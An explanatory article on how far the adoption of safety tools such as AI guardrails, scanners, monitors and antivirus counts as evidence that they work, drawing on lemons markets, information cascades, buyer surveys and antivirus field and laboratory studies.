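# Adoption as evidence that AI safety tools work

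## What adoption can say about whether a safety tool works

AI safety tools are products that companies put around an AI system to limit the harm it can cause or suffer. Sellers often cite the number of customers, downloads or installations as a reason to trust a tool, and buyers often accept this. In computer security, people have long made the same inference from wide use to good performance about antivirus programs, firewalls and the seals that websites display. How strong this evidence is depends on why buyers chose a product and what they could observe once they had it.

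A guardrail is a filter that checks what goes into or comes out of a language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, and blocks or flags anything that breaks its rules. A bank might use one to stop its customer-service chatbot from sending a reply that contains someone else's account number. A scanner checks a file, a model or an add-on for danger before anyone uses it. For example, when a developer downloads an add-on for a coding assistant, a scanner can check it for hidden commands that would copy passwords. A monitor watches an AI agent, a model that takes actions such as editing files or sending email, and can stop the agent or raise an alarm. A company that lets an agent tidy its servers might use a monitor to stop the agent from deleting the customer database.

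Testers describe such tools with two rates. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that a tool flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. If a tester sends 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages through a guardrail, and it flags 90 of the former and 20 of the latter, its detection rate is 90% and its false-positive rate 2%. Each rate needs the other, since a filter that blocks everything detects 100% of harm. (When harmful items are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than real ones.)

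Both rates usually come from controlled tests, and they describe a tool's efficacy, which is how well it does its job under test conditions. Field effectiveness is how much the tool reduces harm when real users run it against real threats. A tool with high efficacy can be less effective in the field because staff install it badly or switch it off when it slows them down, or because attackers send kinds of messages that the test set left out.

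Adoption is how widely people buy, install, download or switch on a tool, and the usual measures of it record different things. Sales show that someone paid. Download counts include abandoned trials and automatic fetches. A survey records what respondents believe their company runs. An acquisition shows what one company would pay for another, perhaps for its engineers or customer list. A count of users with a setting that is on by default includes everyone who never opened the settings page. None of these measures how much harm a tool prevented, so adoption can only be indirect evidence of efficacy or field effectiveness.

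### Adoption as a likelihood ratio

Indirect evidence can still be good evidence. The standard way to weigh it is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable an observation is if the tool works than if it does not. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds that the tool works:

new odds = old odds × (probability of adoption if the tool works ÷ probability of adoption if it is useless)

Suppose, for illustration, that a buyer thinks a guardrail has a 50% chance of working, which is odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that 60% of firms would adopt it if it worked and 50% would adopt it if it were useless. Learning that one randomly chosen firm has adopted it multiplies the buyer's odds by 60/50, or 1.2, which raises the probability to about 55%. If firms could see the guardrail's results and only 10% would adopt a useless one, the same observation would multiply the odds by 60/10, or 6, and raise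 the probability to about 86%.

In both versions, 60% of firms adopt the guardrail if it works. The versions differ only in how many firms would adopt it if it were useless, a number that sales reports don't include.

More adopters provide stronger evidence if they decided independently and refusals are counted too. If ten firms each adopted independently, the ratios multiply to 1.2 to the tenth power, or about 6.2, which is as good as one adopter who could see results. A refusal in the first version has a ratio of 40/50, or 0.8, so six adoptions and four refusals give a combined ratio of about 1.22, which puts belief back at 55%. A page of customer logos on the seller's website would show only the six adopters.

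Economists have several explanations for why a useless tool can sell nearly as well as a working one, and why buyers' decisions can depend on each other.

### Lemons: the seller knows and the buyer does not

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) considers a used-car market where owners know whether their car is good or bad (a "lemon") and buyers cannot tell. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) applies the idea to security products and illustrates it with a market of 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each. Buyers who think either equally likely will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons come to market. Buyers notice, and the price drops to $1,000.

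When there are many grades of quality, the market can disappear. In Akerlof's version, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. At any price p up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell, so the average car on offer has quality p/2. A buyer values that car at only three quarters of p, so nobody buys, even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

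Anderson used this to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones even in fairly competitive markets. Moore's *Security Economics Knowledge Guide* (2023) applies the same reasoning to secure software: buyers have no reason to believe a vendor's assurances, so they refuse to pay extra for security, and vendors stop spending on it.

In a lemons market, buyers cannot tell good tools from bad, so they adopt both at similar rates, which pulls the likelihood ratio towards 1. Makers of good tools also withdraw, so the starting belief should be lower too. If only one tool in five on the market works, the starting odds are 1 to 4, and a likelihood ratio of 1.2 brings belief to about 23%, compared with 55% in the first example.

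Anderson also gives a cruder reason why purchases are weak evidence of quality. Managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from big-name suppliers, because this lowers their risk of being fired if something goes wrong.

### Silver bullets: neither side knows

Akerlof's car owner has driven the car. Whether a security vendor has any comparable knowledge is a fair question, and Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, answered that it usually has none. That a buyer lacks information, he pointed out, does not show that the seller has it. He sorted markets by who knows what:

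| | Buyer knows | Buyer does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller knows** | Ordinary goods | Lemons (used cars) |
| **Seller does not know** | "Limes" (insurance, where customers know their own risks best) | Silver bullets (security) |

A buyer should compare a safety tool's price with the loss it is expected to prevent. If an attack costs C and happens with probability p, the expected loss is Cp. A tool that cuts the cost by a fraction S and the probability by a fraction s is worth Cp(S + s − sS). For a $1 million attack with a 10% chance, a tool that halves both saves $75,000 on average, so it is worth buying at any price below that. Companies routinely do harder calculations, but Grigg argued that they don't do this one because nobody can supply S and s.

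His example is a burglar alarm. An owner can check that it arms, disarms and beeps, but those checks don't show that it reduces burglary. Pretending to be a burglar is a poor test, because the owner lacks a burglar's knowledge. If he hires a real one, he has to judge whether the burglar is competent, typical and honest about what he found. Even a real break-in is weak evidence about the next, since the next intruder will look for different gaps. An alarm is harder to test than a garden gate, which anyone can test by kicking it, because burglars adapt to the defence.

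What might repair the market depends on whether sellers know the quality of their goods. If they do, a good seller can prove that quality with an offer that a bad one could not afford to make, such as a guarantee. Some security vendors do sell product warranties. But when sellers don't know, even an honest and confident vendor may be mistaken, so its confidence is not evidence of quality.

Grigg also described how such a market settles on certain products anyway. After a breach, the victim suffers bad publicity on top of the direct loss, and its competitors protect themselves by pointing out what the victim lacked. If three firms each have a different product, A, B or C, and one suffers a breach, the other two can blame it for not having theirs. A firm that buys all three is safe from that blame, so all three firms end up with the same set, which they call best practice. Chance early on decides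 much of what gets into the set. Dropping a product from the set exposes a firm to blame, so products stay even when many people criticise them. Nearly every firm in an industry can therefore adopt a product without anyone having learned whether it works.

Grigg presented his argument as a hypothesis supported by anecdote, and said he knew of no study that had tested either his view or the lemons view. In Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), he discussed research that Microsoft and the security company RSA had commissioned from the analyst firm Forrester. Nearly every company in it rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. This strongly supports the claim that buyers do not know how effective their security is, but, as Grigg conceded, it doesn't show whether sellers know.

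Both models probably apply in part to AI safety tools. The maker of a guardrail can measure its detection rate on a large set of harmful messages, but the buyer may never see the result, so the market is a market for lemons with respect to efficacy. Neither the maker nor the hospital knows in advance how much harm the guardrail will prevent at that particular hospital, against people who adapt to it.

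### Cascades: buyers who copy buyers

Even if every buyer had some useful private knowledge, adoption figures might not reflect it. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can happen, using a model in which people choose one after another and see earlier choices but not the reasons for them.

For example, a bank, an insurer and a hospital might consider the same guardrail in that order. Before any trials, the guardrail is as likely to work as not. Each organisation runs a small private trial, which gives the right answer 75% of the time.

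The bank has only its own trial to go on, and it buys because the trial went well. The insurer sees the purchase and can infer that the bank's trial went well. It buys if its own trial also went well, but if its trial went badly, the two results cancel out and it may as well toss a coin. Suppose the insurer buys, so the hospital sees two purchases. The hospital knows that the bank's trial went well and that the insurer's probably did too. Together these outweigh one bad result, so the hospital buys regardless of its own trial's result.

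The hospital would have bought the tool whatever its own trial showed, so later firms learn nothing from its purchase. A fourth firm is therefore in the same position as the hospital was, and it buys too, as does every firm after it. This is called an information cascade, and each firm in it acts rationally.

If p is the accuracy of a private trial, the chance that the market ends in the correct cascade is p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. For p = 0.75 this is about 81%, so almost one time in five everyone buys a useless tool or everyone refuses a good one. For p = 0.55 the chance of a correct cascade falls to 57%.

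The same formula gives the likelihood ratio when everybody has bought. At 75% accuracy it is 81 to 19, or about 4.2. A single firm that followed its own trial would give a ratio of 3. A thousand adopters in a cascade are therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one independent adopter, while ten independent adopters would give a ratio of 3 to the tenth power, or over 59,000.

Adoption can be weaker evidence when the first buyer is known to have slightly better information than the rest. The second buyer then copies the first, as do later buyers, so all their decisions reflect one buyer's trial. A famous early customer can have this effect.

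The remedy in the model is to publish trial results. In the 1992 calculations, at 75% accuracy, one public release of a trial result per thousand buyers raised the chance that the market was in the right cascade to 86%, and ten releases raised it to 98%. Wrong cascades break easily because so little information supports them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, contrasts this with a market where buyers can see all earlier trial results as well as purchases, and where beliefs come arbitrarily close to the truth as the number of buyers grows.

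Studies of real choices support the same conclusion, though they concern cheaper goods. The review describes an experiment with several separate online music markets, in which people could see what others had downloaded. A song's rank in one market correlated only very weakly with its rank in another, so popularity depended heavily on chance. The review also cites a study of free software on the download site CNET, where downloads fell steeply as a program's popularity rank dropped. The researchers attributed this pattern to cascades rather than to several rival explanations.

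The simple model is limited because it assumes a yes-or-no choice. A firm can buy ten licences or ten thousand, and if the amount varies with the buyer's confidence, others can learn from it. Public customer lists closely resemble the model, though, because they name buyers without giving their reasons.

### Rules, defaults and failures that nobody sees

Many firms buy a safety tool because a regulation, a contract or an auditor requires one, which makes adoption weaker evidence that the tool works. In the favourable case described earlier, 60% of firms would adopt a working guardrail and only 10% a useless one. Suppose half of all firms must now install it whatever its quality, while the other half choose as before. Adoption is then 80% (50% plus 30%) if the guardrail works and 55% (50% plus 5%) if it is useless. The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to about 1.45, and an adopter picked at random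 raises belief that the tool works only to 59%, even though half the market still consists of well-informed buyers. A default setting has the same effect because it adds the same block of users whether or not the tool works.

If the people who wrote the rule tested the product, the rule may be good evidence, but that evidence comes from their test, and the number of firms that obeyed adds nothing to it. Anderson gives a reason to look at who does the testing. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme for evaluating secure computers, the government carried out the evaluations because it would rely on the results. The later Common Criteria let vendors pay for their own evaluations, which gave them a motive to look for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions. Anderson was involved in half a dozen or so disputed cases and did not find the scheme satisfactory in any of them.

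A firm that installs a useless tool often cannot learn from experience that it is useless. Venture in Security's *Cybersecurity is not a market for lemons*, an essay by two practitioners who take up Grigg's argument, describes a security chief whose new product raises no alerts. This could mean either that nobody is attempting the attack it is meant to detect or that the product does not work.

A year without a successful attack is weak evidence that a safety tool works, even if every successful attack eventually comes to light. Suppose a firm has a 5% chance of a serious attack in a given year. Its chance of a quiet year is 95% with a useless tool and 99% with a tool that stops four attacks in five. A quiet year therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.04, which raises a 50% belief that the tool works to 51%. Most customers of a useless product will have quiet years, be satisfied, and renew.

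Pooling experience across firms would help, but Moore notes that most firms don't disclose incidents unless a law requires it, so others cannot estimate how often incidents happen or what they cost. A California statute from the early 2000s required companies to tell people when their identity data had leaked. Grigg credits it with exposing a wave of breaches in 2005 of a kind that companies had previously hushed up.

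### What security buyers reported in 2020

Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020) is the most direct attempt to find out from actual buyers how far they resemble the ones in these models. The consultant Joseph Hubback, who wrote it, held more than 100 confidential one-to-one interviews between April and September 2020, most lasting about an hour. Around half the interviewees were chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives responsible for a company's security. The others included vendors, company chairs and chief executives, testing organisations, government agencies and regulators.

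Ninety per cent of them said security technology has an efficacy problem that weakens defences. One CISO described the buying process as "we buy it, and then we cross our fingers". When Hubback asked how organisations evaluate efficacy, nobody referred to a common definition, and almost everyone needed a couple of minutes to think. More than half of the CISOs said, unprompted, that peers' opinions were a key part of their decision. About 35% mentioned certificates or standards. Only about 20% mentioned penetration testing, in which a firm pays people to attack its systems, and only a couple of those spent more than $10,000 on a test.

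One chief technology officer estimated that 80% of organisations do not really investigate whether a tool does its job and want only to satisfy a compliance objective, 19% examine the tool and its logs, and 1% run a full set of tests. This is one person's estimate, though some other interviewees broadly agreed when Hubback put it to them. To apply it to the running example, suppose the 80% adopt at a rate of 50% whether or not the tool works, the 19% at 60% if it works and 50% if it doesn't, and the 1% at 60% and 10%. The overall adoption rate is then about 1.05 times as high for a tool that works as for one that doesn't. Hubback asked whether the many buyers who rely on peers are all depending on that 1%.

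The study used Akerlof's explanation for these findings, but its method is weaker here. Hubback put the hypothesis of a broken market to interviewees after the open questions, and everyone who saw an efficacy problem agreed with it. People are more likely to agree with an explanation an interviewer offers than to come up with it themselves, and this one lets buyers blame the market for their own purchases. The interviews also don't settle whether the lemons or the silver bullets theory is right, since ignorant buyers are consistent with both.

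Garrison Technology paid for Hubback's time. Garrison sells what it calls high-end isolation products, which use dedicated hardware to keep malicious web code away from a company's systems. Around two thirds of the participants favoured independent, transparent assessment of products, and the study recommends that buyers demand it. As a maker of expensive, high-assurance equipment, Garrison stands to gain if they do. The study names Garrison among vendors that serve both the most secure government environments and private firms, and discloses the funding in a note. It also states that the sponsors helped with problem solving and analysis while Hubback kept editorial control. In *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy Report* (2020), the trade association techUK presented the study as a joint release by Debate Security and Garrison.

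This interest matters most for the headline figure. Hubback tested no products, so the 90% is a share of opinions. The study's definition of efficacy is also unusually broad. It includes how easy a product is to run, how well its makers built it and how trustworthy the vendor is, as well as whether it does its job. Someone annoyed by a firewall's settings could belong to the 90%. The answers about buying habits deserve more trust, because CISOs who say they rely on peers and seldom test are admitting to something unflattering, and Garrison's money gave them no obvious reason to invent it.

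### When adoption does carry information

Adoption can still be useful evidence in general. People choose restaurants by how full they are and do reasonably well. Akerlof listed several institutions that protect buyers from lemons, including brand names. Disappointed customers can stop coming back, so a chain has a reason to keep its hamburgers decent. But restaurants have features that many security purchases lack. Diners can judge the meal within the hour, they mostly follow their own taste, and they can go elsewhere tomorrow.

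Some security buyers come close to this. According to the Debate Security study, the more secrecy-minded parts of government inspect a product's design and construction, review the vendor's organisation and gather their own facts, whereas private firms mostly compare documents. A telecommunications CISO in the study described detailed laboratory tests that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. When such a buyer selects a tool, the ratio may well be nearer 6 than 1.2. If ten ordinary customers then buy the tool because this buyer did, their purchases add no further evidence.

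How independent buyers' decisions are depends on what they tell each other. Venture in Security describes rapid growth in private communities where security chiefs compare notes on products away from vendors, but warns that this feedback can be biased and anecdotal. Sharing test results and incident records brings members closer to the market in which everyone sees everyone's trials, while sharing only the names of what they bought contributes to a cascade, in which buyers copy each other's choices.

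Freedom to leave matters because a renewal, unlike a first purchase, can reflect experience with the product. Anderson stresses how hard software vendors work to raise the cost of switching, and a customer who stays because moving would be expensive gives others no evidence that the product works. Departures can reveal more. The 1992 cascades paper describes a New Mexico village where 84 growers got access to a hybrid seed corn. By 1947 some 60% of them had adopted it, but two years later the figure was 3%. After trying the corn, the villagers had decided that it tasted worse, and they were able to go back to the old seed.

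The corn also yielded three times as much as the old variety, so inferring a poor yield from the collapse in adoption would have been a bad mistake. Adoption depends on what users notice and care about, which may not be the property in question. Users notice at once when a guardrail blocks a harmless request, and they complain, but they may never notice a harmful request that it let through. Long, voluntary use of a guardrail is therefore probably better evidence that its false-positive rate is tolerable than that its detection rate is high.

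### Weak evidence, no evidence, or evidence against

People who object to the argument from popularity often confuse three claims: that adoption is weak evidence that a tool works, that it is no evidence, and that the tool fails. Adoption is weak evidence if it is only slightly more likely when the tool works than when it doesn't, which makes the likelihood ratio a little above 1. Belief that the tool works should then rise slightly, and a modest independent test would outweigh the adoption figures. Adoption is no evidence if the ratio is exactly 1, as it would be if a rule made every firm buy the tool. A tool that had a 50% chance of working before the figures came in would then still have a 50% chance, so the objection doesn't show that the tool fails.

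The claim that adoption is evidence against a tool is much stronger. It requires firms to be more likely to adopt a useless tool than a working one. If 40% of firms would adopt a working tool and 50% a useless one, the ratio is 0.8, and learning that a firm has adopted the tool should lower the probability that it works from 50% to 44%. Buyers' ignorance can only lower the ratio to 1, so something else must favour the useless tool.

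Widely adopted tools could be less effective than others for several reasons. A vendor that spends less on engineering has more to spend on selling, and the Debate Security study quotes figures for six large security companies that put 41% of their combined revenue into sales and marketing. One interviewee in the study claimed that more secure products sell poorly and that engineers therefore work on what will sell. Another, the founder of a testing company, said that products decline after a successful flotation or sale because the best staff sell their shares and leave. If so, an acquisition would be a mildly bad sign for later versions. A guardrail that rarely blocks anything would also please its users, for the reason already given. These explanations are all plausible, but the two from interviewees each rest on one person's word.

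Popularity can also make a tool less effective in the field, even if its design is sound. An attacker who finds a way past a product can reuse it against every customer, so attackers concentrate on the products with the most customers. As adoption grew, a tool could perform as well as before on a fixed test but protect its users less well in practice.

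## Antivirus: laboratory scores and results on people's own computers

Antivirus programs try to find and stop malware, which is software written to harm or exploit a computer's owner. *Measuring the health of antivirus ecosystems* (Lalonde Lévesque, Somayaji and colleagues, 2015) found antivirus programs on about 90% of the more than 100 million Windows computers it sampled in 2014. Laboratories have scored these programs for decades, and a few research teams have followed them on people's own computers, so antivirus allows an unusually direct comparison of adoption, efficacy and field effectiveness.

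The oldest detection method compares each file with signatures, which are patterns the antivirus maker took from known malware. Malware authors can often evade a signature by changing a file slightly, so makers have added other methods. Reputation services look up a file or web address in the maker's online database. Behaviour monitors watch a program as it runs and stop it if it acts like malware, for example by encrypting every document on the disk.

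The online databases probably help popular products more. They are updated with reports that customers' computers send in automatically, so a maker with many customers may see a new threat sooner. This would partly offset the extra attention that attackers give popular products, and it means that adoption can sometimes improve a tool as well as reflect its quality.

### How laboratories choose their malware

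A detection rate depends heavily on which malware the laboratory picks. An early way to choose samples was the WildList, started in 1993, which listed malware that security professionals had seen on real computers. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Comparative Review* (2017) explains that a product had to block every file on the WildList to earn the VB100 award. The WildList came out only once a month, so in 2013 the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body that includes antivirus makers and test laboratories, started a Real Time Threat List. The Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives used the 500 most prevalent samples from that list in its *Business Security Test 2016* (2016).

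Labs can test antivirus only on files that someone has already recognised as malware, and by then antivirus makers may well know about them too. The programmer Robert O'Callahan raised this objection to a 2016 test in which Microsoft's product blocked 1,570 of 1,619 samples, or 97%. In *A Followup About AV Test Reports*, O'Callahan (2017) supposed that 20% of real attacks use malware that nobody has classified yet, and that antivirus catches none of it. Adding 405 such samples to the test would lower Microsoft's score to 77.6% and the top score, F-Secure's, to 79.9%. He expected detection to be near zero because malware authors can keep altering a file until the major products stop recognising it, and only then release it.

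Both of O'Callahan's inputs were guesses. A reader pointed out that he had overlooked the test report's account of its samples, which said that AV-Comparatives ran its own program to search the web for malicious sites. He accepted the correction but replied that the report still didn't give the time between finding a sample and testing it.

That delay can be long. For AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), the laboratory stopped collecting samples at the start of February and tested products at the start of March, which gave makers about four weeks to catch up. AV-Comparatives' separate web-based test is harder in this respect, because it sends each product to malicious addresses that are live at the time. SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report Home Anti-Malware* (2026) describes a test that mixes live public threats with targeted attacks that use well-established techniques.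 AMTSO's record of SE Labs' tests from the same quarter, *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026), shows which vendors the laboratory included and how it described the attacks.

### The Montreal trial

A field trial avoids the need to choose malware samples, because participants encounter malware while using their computers. *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018) describes a four-month trial that began in November 2011. The researchers recruited 50 people, mostly students, through advertisements at the Université de Montréal and sold them identical laptops at a discount. Participants kept the laptops afterwards, so they had a reason to treat them as their own. All the laptops ran a Trend Micro antivirus product.

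Once a month, participants brought in their laptops and answered questions about them. A researcher ran several diagnostic programs, checked the files and processes they found against online databases, and investigated anything that nobody had rated. The team used these checks to find threats that the antivirus had missed.

The antivirus flagged 95 different threats on 19 laptops and missed another 20, which the researchers found on 10 laptops. It therefore caught 95 of 115, or 83%. Of the 20 it missed, 12 were unwanted software and 7 were adware, which shows advertisements or redirects searches. These 19 were all toolbars or other browser add-ons that users had installed without realising it. The remaining one was a fake antivirus program that shut down the user's applications and asked for payment details. Without the 12 pieces of unwanted software, the detection rate is 95 of 103, or 92%.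 Two laboratories had scored the product at 98% and 99%.

The gap between laboratory and field results depends heavily on how the researchers classified those 20 files. An earlier account, *Evaluating Anti-Virus Products with Field Studies* (Lalonde-Lévesque, Davis and colleagues, 2012), counted 2 of them as clean, 7 as unwanted software, 9 as adware and 2 as confirmed or possible malware. If only those last 2 count as misses, the product caught 95 of 97 threats, or 98%, and the gap disappears.

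Months after the trial, the researchers scanned the 19 files they had been able to keep, and Trend Micro's product still flagged none of them. The company had had enough time to add signatures, so it may not have thought these toolbars should be blocked. If so, part of the gap between laboratory scores and results on people's computers reflects a disagreement about what antivirus software should block.

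The comparison with the laboratory tests has other weaknesses. The 2018 paper describes the laboratory tests as covering the same period as the trial, but it dates both laboratory reports to 2013. One of those reports reviewed products on Windows 8, whereas the laptops in the trial ran Windows 7. The papers on the trial also name different products: Titanium Maximum Security, a home product, in the 2012 paper, and OfficeScan, a business product, in the 2018 paper.

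The 92% figure is also based on only 103 threats. If the threats had been independent of each other, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 85% to 96%. But one participant accounted for 28 of the detections, so the threats were not independent and the real uncertainty is larger. Some of the 95 detections may have been false alarms, and the diagnostic programs may have missed some malware. Either error would make the true detection rate lower than the reported one. The researchers also set the antivirus to update and scan the whole computer every day, which doesn't happen on many home computers.

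Because every laptop had antivirus, the trial could measure the share of threats that the product caught but not how many infections it prevented. The researchers argued that at least 38% of participants (the 19 with detections) could have been infected without it. That is plausible, but some of the blocked files might never have run, and the trial had no comparison group without antivirus to test this.

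Trend Micro supplied the licences and helped to fund the trial, along with Canadian public research funders. Its funding would be a stronger reason to doubt the results if the product had looked better in the trial than in laboratory tests.

### What the participants noticed

Participants in the trial also rated their protection from 1 to 10 every month, and these ratings bear directly on whether customer satisfaction is evidence that a product works. Those whose antivirus missed at least one threat gave an average rating of 7.07, and those without an infection gave 7.81. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

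Only ten people had a missed threat, and with a group that small, a real difference of this size would be statistically significant less than a third of the time. So users may have been able to tell the difference, and the ratings may well have fallen a little when the product failed. But those ten people still gave their antivirus 7 out of 10, a score that would probably not lead many customers to look for a replacement.

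In the 15 questionnaires about missed threats, participants reported strange behaviour in eight cases and none in seven. The missed threats were mostly adware and toolbars, which change the browser's home page or put advertisements on the screen. Users would probably notice even fewer failures to stop malware that quietly copies passwords, because it produces far fewer visible signs.

In each month, between 60% and 72% of participants said a pop-up from the antivirus comforted them because it showed that the program was working, and between 30% and 41% said the product interacted with them too little. The researchers had set the antivirus to stay silent unless it found something, and they suggested that some people find interaction reassuring. A maker could therefore please customers by announcing its successes more often, without catching more malware.

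### Infection surveys and Microsoft's records

Surveys of infected users can make antivirus look useless. In their paper on the trial, Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues cite a survey by Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, in which 31% of users reported a virus on their home computer in 2010. They report that 84% of those users had some kind of security software.

Out of 1,000 users, that would be 310 with an infection, of whom about 260 had security software and 50 did not. What this implies depends on how common the software was among all users:

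| Users with security software, out of 1,000 | Infection rate with software | Infection rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 35% | 20% |
| 840 | 31% | 31% |
| 900 | 29% | 50% |

The same 84% could thus occur whether the software helps, does nothing or does harm. If nearly everyone adopts a product, most victims will be adopters even if it works well.

The answers are also unreliable. Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues judged in their 2013 paper on the trial, *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections*, that self-reported infection rates are probably quite inaccurate. Someone may report a virus because their antivirus announced that it had caught one, which would count a success as a failure. Others may have installed the software only after an infection. "Security software" also included firewalls and spam filters.

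In direct comparisons, computers with working antivirus are infected less often than computers without it. Every month, Windows Update runs Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool, which looks for certain common kinds of malware and records whether the computer has working antivirus. Using four months of this data from 2014, Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues found an average infection rate of 1.33% among users whose antivirus was running and up to date the whole time. The rate was 21.43%, about 16 times as high, among users whose antivirus was missing, off, expired or outdated.

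Other comparisons found smaller differences. Microsoft's *New infection rate data for unprotected computers*, which covers the year to mid-2013, gives an infection rate 7.1 times as high for computers that never had protection as for those that always did. ITBusiness.ca reported an earlier Microsoft figure of 5.5 times. The security company SurfRight found infections on 32% of protected computers and 46% of unprotected ones in 2009, but people who chose to run its scanner may already have suspected a problem.

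None of these studies assigned antivirus at random. People who keep it up to date may also install other updates promptly and avoid pirated software. Some malware switches antivirus off, so an infection can cause a computer to count as unprotected. Microsoft makes an antivirus product, and its removal tool looks only for well-known threats, which other makers' products are likely to recognise too. The true effect could be considerably smaller than 16-fold, but only a large bias could explain these differences entirely.

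The same records show how much an installation count can overstate protection. In any given month of 2014, 11% to 12% of computers with antivirus did not have it running with current signatures. Microsoft reported that more than half of the unprotected Windows 8 computers were unprotected because their antivirus had expired. Windows 8 also turned on Microsoft's own antivirus automatically if no other was running, so some of that product's users had never chosen it.

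About a third of users had also switched vendors by the end of the four months, compared with 8.2% of those with no detected infection. The researchers suggested that infections might drive people to switch, which would make switching a useful sign that a product had failed. But the two switching rates cannot describe the same group. Only about 2% of users with antivirus had an infection, so even if all of them had switched, the overall rate would have been about 10%.

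The study also tested whether a dominant product puts a country at risk, for instance because one new piece of malware can get past everyone's defences. Across 126 countries, a larger market share for the leading vendor was associated with more infections once the researchers controlled for other factors, but the simple correlation was weak and not significant. By the study's own threshold, the link held only for unprotected users, whereas a shared weakness in the leading product should produce the opposite pattern.

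### The best product depends on who uses it

Infection rates also depend on what people do with their computers. In the Montreal trial, 12 of the 14 participants who used peer-to-peer file sharing encountered at least one threat, compared with 11 of the other 36. Participants who described themselves as skilled with computers were at higher risk, perhaps because they used their computers more or took more chances. A product that appeals to such people could have a higher infection rate than a worse product that appeals to cautious people.

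In 2016, Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues presented a large comparison of antivirus products in everyday use, based on Microsoft's data. The rankings changed with the population studied, and performance varied significantly with users' age group, gender and socio-economic status. Microsoft, which makes antivirus software itself, had close ties to the study, since one of the four researchers worked there and another had recently left.

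Their finding limits what one customer can learn from another. A product's success among office workers is weaker evidence that it will work for a household of teenagers, even if the office workers judged it correctly. Laboratory rankings are also limited, because a laboratory that tests every product on identical machines with the same threats is in effect testing for one kind of user.

### The Imperva report

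Claims that a popular tool fails need as much checking as claims that it works. Imperva's widely discussed *Assessing the Effectiveness of Antivirus Solutions*, published in December 2012, put the initial detection rate for newly created viruses at less than 5%. Imperva, which sold protection for websites and databases, stood to gain from its recommendations that companies spend more on detecting abnormal behaviour, such as unusual access to their databases, and that rule-makers ease requirements to buy antivirus.

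Imperva and students from the Technion, an Israeli university, collected 82 malware samples from decoy servers, Google searches and hacker forums. They submitted the samples every week for six weeks to VirusTotal, a free website that scanned each file with about 40 antivirus products.

VirusTotal warns against using its service to compare antivirus products. It runs command-line versions, which can behave differently from the programs people install, and some of its scanners have settings meant for company networks, where makers tolerate more false alarms. VirusTotal also scans a file without running it on a customer's computer, so behaviour monitors can't observe what the file does. In the March 2026 test by AV-Comparatives, online scans missed 3.2% of the malware on average, but only 0.21% got past the products once the missed files had been run.

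Imperva replied that it had not meant to compare products and that samples picked up around the web resemble what companies face. But the report names the products with the best detection and charts the six least effective. It also does not show how Imperva calculated the figure of less than 5%. For the one file that Imperva tracked daily, detection rose from about 30% of products to nearly 80% in about a week. The study used only 82 samples and had no set of harmless files for comparison, so it could not show whether antivirus software works in general.

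Some of the report's findings seem to conflict with its claim that a product's popularity does not reflect its effectiveness. It lists Avast as the most popular antivirus, with 17.4% of the market, and names it among the products with the best detection. It also notes that the best-known products gave the best coverage when used alone.

Part of Imperva's criticism is better supported. All its samples were new versions of known malware, and the products it charted took up to four weeks to detect those they had initially missed. Of 12 files that fewer than a quarter of products detected at the start, none came close to 50% detection during the study. A test that uses malware collected a month earlier would miss much of this weakness.

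### What near-perfect scores can still show

By 2026, the leading tests had little room left at the top. AV-Comparatives ran 20 consumer products against 10,000 malware samples in March, and all of them blocked more than 99%. The laboratory had even made the set slightly harder by removing some older samples that every product detected. These results illustrate the range:

| Product | Malware missed, out of 10,000 | False alarms | Detected offline by scanning |
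|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 2 | 19 | 98.6% |
| Kaspersky | 3 | 2 | 92.1% |
| Microsoft | 7 | 3 | 89.2% |
| K7 | 41 | 24 | 95.1% |
| Panda | 83 | 54 | 56.1% |
| Trend Micro | 91 | 8 | 85.6% |

Trend Micro's product missed about 45 times as many samples as F-Secure's, although their protection rates of 99.09% and 99.98% look similar. With 10,000 samples, that difference is too large to attribute to chance. The difference between 2 misses and 7 could be due to chance, and AV-Comparatives placed F-Secure, Kaspersky and Microsoft in the same statistical group. Its *Real-World Protection Test Methodology* advises treating products in one group as equally effective if their false-alarm rates are below average. It also cautions that a score of 100% shows only that a product stopped the samples in that test.

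Rankings can exaggerate tiny differences. In March and April 2018, Microsoft's antivirus stopped 5,678 of 5,680 samples in tests by the German laboratory AV-TEST. Microsoft reported that this result put the product in 11th place out of 15, tied with three others.

False alarms now separate some products more clearly than missed malware does. F-Secure had the joint-best protection rate in March 2026 but lost the top award because it flagged 19 harmless files, while Microsoft kept the award with slightly more misses and only 3 false alarms. Offline results also vary widely. Panda's offline scan recognised barely half of the malware, which would matter to someone who often opens files from USB sticks while travelling without an internet connection.

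A pass mark doesn't show most of these differences. AV-Comparatives approved 15 of 16 business products in July 2026, according to J-Stories' *Independent testing shows which business security products actually hold up* (2026). To be approved, a product had to block at least 90% of malware in each of two tests, among other requirements. Approval is useful evidence that a product meets a minimum standard, but it hardly helps a buyer choose among the 15.

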